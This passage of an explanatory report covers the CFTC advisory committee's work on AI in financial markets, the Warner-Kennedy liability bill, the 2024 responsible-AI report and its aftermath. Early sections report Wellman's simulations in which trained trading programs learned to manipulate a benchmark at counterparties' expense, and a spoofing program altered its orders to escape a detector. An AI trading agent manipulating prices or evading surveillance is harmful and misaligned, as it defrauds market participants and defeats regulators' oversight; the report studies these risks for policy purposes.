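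According to the CFTC transcript, both trained programs learned to manipulate the benchmark. They made less in the market than a program with no such contracts, but more overall. A market maker, a trader who constantly offers to buy and sell, made manipulation harder but did not stop it. The manipulators lost money to the other traders, who did slightly better than usual and so would have little reason to complain. The losses fell on the other parties to the contracts.

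The experiment shows that this can happen but does not measure how often. Trading firms keep their strategies secret, as Wellman told the Senate. The researchers also included the contracts in the programs' goal, and a firm that does the same could foresee the incentive this creates. According to Crowell's *Senate Hearing on AI and Financial Services*, former CFTC official Daniel Gorfine argued at the hearing that good controls and governance should prevent a model from manipulating prices. That is sensible advice, but it does not settle who is liable when a firm has no such controls or they fail.

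Better detection may not solve the problem either. In another simulation, Wellman's group trained a detector to tell a spoofing program from an honest market maker, then changed the spoofer's orders to look more like the market maker's. The spoofer escaped detection, but its manipulation became less effective. Wellman was only somewhat reassured, because a cleverer program might have avoided the trade-off, and he told the committee to prepare for "super manipulators".

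### The Warner-Kennedy bill

Goldsmith Romero pointed to a possible answer in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*. Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, introduced the bill on December 18, 2023, three weeks before the committee met, according to LegiScan's *FAIRR Act* (2023). In *Warner, Kennedy Introduce Legislation to Require Financial Regulators to Respond to AI* (2023), Senator Warner's office presented the bill mainly as a response to AI-generated content that could disrupt markets.

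But its liability section would go further by treating anyone who deployed an AI model as having the state of mind that securities law requires, whether intent or negligence, for whatever the model did. They could avoid this by showing they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation, such as enforcing written policies.

Under a rule like this, Larkfield would have to show that it had, for example, tested the program for manipulation and monitored its trades, and a regulator would not have to find someone there who meant to move the benchmark. This would give firms a reason to look for problems before a regulator does. The rule's weakness is that courts would have to interpret "reasonable steps". If they accepted a well-written policy that nobody followed closely, the loophole would reopen, and if they required too much, firms might avoid useful AI.

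Goldsmith Romero said the bill also provided for "treble damages", but it would instead have tripled the maximum civil penalty, and only for violations involving manipulated media such as deepfakes. The tripled penalty would not have applied to Larkfield's program. The liability section covered only securities law, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces, so it would not have applied to a wheat swap.

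The bill never became law, and AGORA's *FAIRR Act* (2023) lists it as defunct. On August 6, 2026, Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026). According to PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a policy-tracking service's summary, the new bill would give the SEC 180 days to write rules on how securities firms test, monitor and limit their AI.

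### Two tasks for the subcommittee

In January 2024 Goldsmith Romero gave the emerging technologies subcommittee two questions to consider:

1. Should it recommend that the CFTC impose best practices for AI on the firms it regulates, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST?
2. Does the CFTC need powers like those in the Warner-Kennedy bill?

The NIST framework is voluntary, so imposing it would turn Turner Lee's soft law into hard law. Jonah Crane of the advisory firm Klaros Group pointed out that financial regulators mostly said their existing rules already covered AI, while NIST and the White House were writing general standards for every industry. He asked Wellman whether following NIST's framework would be enough to satisfy a financial regulator, or whether firms might face conflicting standards. Wellman replied that regulators would inevitably make mistakes by doing too much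 or too little, and that they needed to learn from them.

Nelson (2024) wrote in *Tech advisory committee begins to mull impact of AI* that Goldsmith Romero had suggested a need for new enforcement powers. Her own wording, that the CFTC "might need comparable authority", was more cautious. The Commission could try to set AI standards through its own rules, but only Congress could change the law on intent.

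## The 2024 report on responsible AI and what followed

The subcommittee finished its report less than four months after Goldsmith Romero gave it those two questions. She devoted the committee's fourth meeting, on May 2, 2024, entirely to AI and called it "AI Day". In her opening statement, she said earlier meetings had examined how AI could harm markets and people's trust in them, and this one would discuss how the CFTC and other organizations could prevent that. She spoke about governance and responsible AI but didn't bring up new enforcement powers again.

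### AI Day and the NIST framework

The CFTC's *Minutes of the May 2, 2024, Meeting* record four presentations before the report. Sunayna Tuteja of the Federal Reserve said its staff were trying out generative AI in a controlled setting, as a "copilot" rather than an independent operator. Todd Conklin presented a Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity, based on 42 interviews. He said financial institutions were cautious about generative AI and that smaller ones lacked the data to develop their own systems.

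Kirsten Wegner runs the Modern Markets Initiative, which represents automated trading firms. In her slides in the CFTC's *AI Day* (2024), she credited automation with more than halving investors' average trading costs over a decade. She also listed its problems, including flash crashes and traders who used the technology to manipulate markets.

Elham Tabassi of NIST explained the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance that Goldsmith Romero had suggested the CFTC might impose. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Larkfield, the hypothetical firm whose program learned to rig a wheat benchmark, might apply them like this:

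- **Govern:** Larkfield decides who is responsible for the program and who can switch it off.
- **Map:** Its staff work out what the program could affect, and notice that the swap rewards it for raising the benchmark.
- **Measure:** They run the program in a simulated market and find that it overpays for wheat just before the swap settles.
- **Manage:** They remove the swap from the program's goal, limit its trading in the last hour and keep checking the results.

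If Larkfield used the framework this way, it could catch the problem before anyone lost money. But the framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so Larkfield could complete the first three steps and decide to do nothing. A regulator that wanted to prevent this would have to add its own requirements.

### What the report found

Nicol Turner Lee and Todd Smith presented the 66-page report, which the CFTC published the same day. It defines responsible AI by five properties:

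- **Fairness:** the AI does not make discriminatory decisions or recommendations.
- **Robustness:** it is not vulnerable to attacks on its performance.
- **Transparency:** people can learn how its developers built and tested it.
- **Explainability:** the system can explain what led to its output.
- **Privacy:** its development and use protect personal information.

The report cites an IBM web page for these properties, and Francesca Rossi had described them to the committee in March 2023. They are useful for judging an AI system, but unlike NIST's list of qualities, they don't include accountability, which Goldsmith Romero had stressed in January.

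The report divides the possible uses of AI by registered entities into five groups:

| Group | Examples of uses | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Trading and investment | Analyzing research, predicting prices, choosing when and where to trade | Models that fit past data too closely, planted false data, many firms trading alike, sudden large losses |
| Customer communications, advice and service | Marketing, chatbots, personalized advice | False statements, bias, misuse of personal data, advice that nobody can explain |
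| Risk management | Setting margin (the collateral traders must post), hedging | Unreliable news sources, false output, unfair margin levels, dependence on a few AI suppliers |
| Regulatory compliance | Watching for manipulation, checking customers' identities, keeping records | False output, bias, decisions that leave no audit trail, dependence on suppliers |
| Back office and operations | Verifying and reconciling trades, reporting | False output, unexplained results, privacy breaches, dependence on suppliers |

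Suppose ten firms use similar AI models to trade wheat futures. The models can read thousands of weather and crop reports and find patterns that human analysts would miss. But if someone publishes a false report of a record harvest, all ten models might sell at once. The price would fall, which might cause the models to sell more.

For high-frequency trading, the report suggests a system that alerts a supervisor when trading reaches a set threshold and requires a manual override to continue. A person could then intervene without approving every trade, which would be impossible when trades take milliseconds. If each firm's limit were 500 contracts a minute, a faulty program that tried to sell 5,000 in a minute would stop at 500. Such a limit might have contained the Knight Capital failure, which the report discusses at length although the firm's algorithm did not use AI.

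The limit would work less well against the false harvest report. If each of the ten firms sold 400 contracts, the market would have to absorb 4,000 in a minute, and no supervisor would get an alert. Stopping that would take a market-wide safeguard, such as a circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices move too far. The report mentions circuit breakers in its table of risks but not in its recommendations.

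The committee acknowledged the main weakness of its AI report, a "lack of direct knowledge" about which registered entities were using AI. Firms that disclosed using AI didn't always specify the type or purpose. The report cites a survey in which 99% of financial services leaders said their organizations used AI in some way, but the survey covered the whole industry and any kind of AI. The report's table of uses therefore shows what could go wrong, but not how common or serious the problems were.

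The choice of drafters may have contributed to this gap. None of the subcommittee's 13 listed members worked for a futures exchange or clearinghouse, although the full committee included people from both.

### The five recommendations

The report recommends that the CFTC should:

1. host a public roundtable and have its staff contact registered entities directly, to learn which business functions use AI and which types are most common;
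2. consider defining and adopting an AI risk management framework for the sector, in line with NIST's guidelines, to assess how efficient AI models are and how they might harm consumers;
3. make an inventory of existing regulations related to AI and use it to find gaps in how they deal with AI's risks, possibly leading to staff guidance or new rules;
4. establish a process for aligning its AI policies and practices with those of other federal agencies, including the SEC and the Treasury;
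5. involve its staff in domestic and international discussions of AI, as observers and possibly participants, and seek extra money where possible to build their technical expertise.

In the second recommendation, the drafters cautiously supported imposing best practices such as NIST's, which Goldsmith Romero had asked about in her first January question. They asked the CFTC only to "consider" a framework, but they listed a proposed rule as a possible outcome and wanted the CFTC to base it on what it learned from the roundtable and outreach.

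The report does not answer Goldsmith Romero's second question, whether the CFTC needed powers like those in the Warner-Kennedy bill. None of the recommendations mentions intent or higher penalties. The report describes Wellman's benchmark experiment but does not discuss who should be liable in such a case. The proposed search for gaps in the rules could have led the CFTC to that question, but the report did not ask it to consider liability.

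The report also seems to confuse two bills. It attributes the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act to Warner and Senator Jerry Moran, and says it would require federal agencies to follow NIST's framework. Those details describe a different bill, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act. Readers would not learn from the report that Congress was considering a change to the law on intent, which was why Goldsmith Romero had raised the first bill.

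### Why the drafters advised against a list of AI risks

Existing rules already cover many of the risks, and they apply whether or not a system uses AI. According to the AI report, futures brokers must manage "technological" risks and have policies for testing and supervising automated trading programs. Swap dealers must keep their systems secure and reliable, and exchanges, clearinghouses and data repositories must have similar safeguards.

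The CFTC could therefore have added any missing risks, such as biased training data, to the lists that firms must already consider. The drafters advised against this, "at least initially", and preferred standards for how each firm governs its AI. They gave three main reasons:

- Managing AI takes people from across a firm, including its traders, who might put pressure on a risk team that is supposed to be independent.
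- Firms would have to decide where human oversight belongs and who is qualified to provide it.
- Many firms depend on large technology companies that can refuse to share information about their models.

These are good reasons to think a longer list would not be enough, but they don't show that it would do harm, since the CFTC could require both. The stronger argument for waiting was that nobody yet knew how firms were using AI.

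Two commissioners sent recorded remarks that supported parts of this approach. Summer Mersinger wanted technology-neutral rules, which would address what happens in the market regardless of the tools involved. According to the CFTC transcript, she warned that "intervention before investigation is a dangerous recipe for regulatory overreach". She argued that rules about particular technologies would soon be out of date, so the CFTC should gather facts, compare them with its existing rules and only then decide whether to change anything.

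Pham (2024), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham before the Technology Advisory Committee*, recommended starting from how firms already manage risk. She considered model risk management, the practice of testing and monitoring the models a firm relies on, the key to governing AI. For AI in trading, she suggested looking to existing controls on algorithms.

The drafters agreed with both commissioners about using existing rules and gathering facts first. Unlike the commissioners, they thought advanced AI might be "a novel and unique source of risk" that needs closer attention than other software. Both views can be partly right. A neutral rule is enough to limit runaway orders, because the limit works whether or not a program uses AI. But a rule that depends on a trader's intent leaves Wellman's "AI loophole" open, even if its wording is neutral.

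### Cutinho's objection and the vote

Sunil Cutinho, CME's chief information officer, raised the only objection at the meeting. He found the report confusing because it did not distinguish AI as a discipline from generative AI, which is one form of it. He also thought AI would soon be part of every business activity, so treating it separately, with "yet another governance body", would create risks and conflict with firms' existing risk management.

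His first point is partly right. The report defines generative AI and has a short section on its additional risks, but the table of uses mixes it with older predictive models. The two need different tests, because a chatbot might invent a fact, while a price model is more likely to fail because the market has changed. Turner Lee did not dispute the criticism. She said the subcommittee had struggled over how technical to be, and that the roundtable and outreach would allow more work on the question.

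Carole House replied that she understood the governance recommendation as adapting NIST's framework to the CFTC's markets. Jonah Crane said financial firms had long struggled to apply their existing frameworks to AI, and that the report would help. Justin Slaughter called truly technology-neutral regulation "something of a fantasy", because regulators have to respond to what a technology does. The report does not propose a new governance body, but it leaves open whether each firm should have a separate function for managing AI risk, so Cutinho's concern had some basis.

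The committee adopted the report by 19 votes to none, with Cutinho abstaining. Biagioli first announced 18 votes in favor and then corrected the count. Ten of the 19 had helped draft the report. In January, 12 of the 14 members who voted for the DeFi report had helped draft that one, so the AI report had much broader support outside its own subcommittee. Its supporters included Jennifer Ilkiw of ICE Futures U.S., a competitor of CME, as well as Turner Lee and Steve Suppan, who had both abstained on the DeFi report.

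### What the CFTC did with the recommendations

The CFTC quoted Goldsmith Romero that day as hoping the report would "drive future work by the CFTC and other financial regulators". She had little time to push for that work. In June 2024 President Biden nominated her to lead the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, but the Senate never confirmed her. AI Day was the last meeting she sponsored before she left the CFTC on May 31, 2025.

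**Roundtable and outreach.** On September 21, 2026, the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public roundtables on financial technology. It held the first, on AI, on October 28, almost two and a half years after the committee recommended one. The announcement came from a new Innovation Task Force under a new chairman, Michael Selig, who gave the rapid advance of technology as the reason. The roundtable resembles what the committee wanted, but the announcement doesn't mention the report, and there is no evidence that the report caused it.

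**A framework based on NIST's.** The CFTC does not appear to have proposed a rule to implement one.

**An inventory of regulations.** The closest thing to this inventory was an advisory that CFTC staff issued on December 5, 2024. They reminded registered entities that existing rules apply when they use AI, including AI from outside suppliers, and gave examples of rules that might apply to particular uses. These examples overlap with the inventory, but the staff did not analyze gaps in the rules or create new duties. The committee's report may have helped the staff, but they also drew on public comments about AI that they had requested in January 2024, more than three months before the committee adopted the report. The advisory was also close to what Pham and Mersinger had wanted.

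Much of the policy that the report wanted the CFTC to align with soon changed. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, and the White House replaced its guidance on federal agencies' use of AI that April. In June the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of AI and similar tools. The report had told firms registered with both the SEC and the CFTC to watch that proposal. NIST's framework survived because Congress had called for it in a 2020 law, so it did not depend on Biden's order. The report's second recommendation therefore remained practical.

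**Staff and expertise.** The CFTC named Ted Kaouk its first chief AI officer on May 1, 2024. The appointment fits the report's fifth recommendation but can't have resulted from the report, which the committee adopted the next day. The White House had told federal agencies in March to appoint such officers. In October 2026, Selig said the agency was developing its own AI for market surveillance, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. That work would require some of the expertise the committee had recommended, but it came much later and under different leadership.

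### The committee's replacement and Selig's policy

The committee did not meet again under its old name. In January 2026 Selig announced its replacement, the Innovation Advisory Committee, which he filled largely with chief executives from exchanges, crypto companies and prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events. The CFTC scheduled the new committee's first meeting for August 20, 2026, according to Traders Magazine's *CFTC Releases Agenda for First Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026). The topics were the regulation of crypto, AI and prediction markets, two of which had been among Goldsmith Romero's main subjects.

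The October forum shows the CFTC's AI policy under Selig most clearly. *CFTC Innovation Task Force Unveils Agenda for Inaugural Frontier Forum* (2026) described a discussion of "Super Intelligence" and its effects on US markets, with the CFTC encouraging responsible adoption while protecting market participants from new risks. The second session was about agentic finance, in which AI agents hold assets and trade on people's behalf. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), the panel was to consider whether and how the CFTC's rules apply to such trades.

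Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that Selig promised a "grounded" approach that considers the risks, and asked the industry for advice. He also asked who is accountable for what trading software does, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). His example was a refrigerator that earns money by staking ether, or locking it up to help run the Ethereum network. Goldsmith Romero had raised the accountability question in January 2024, and the CFTC was still asking it in late 2026.
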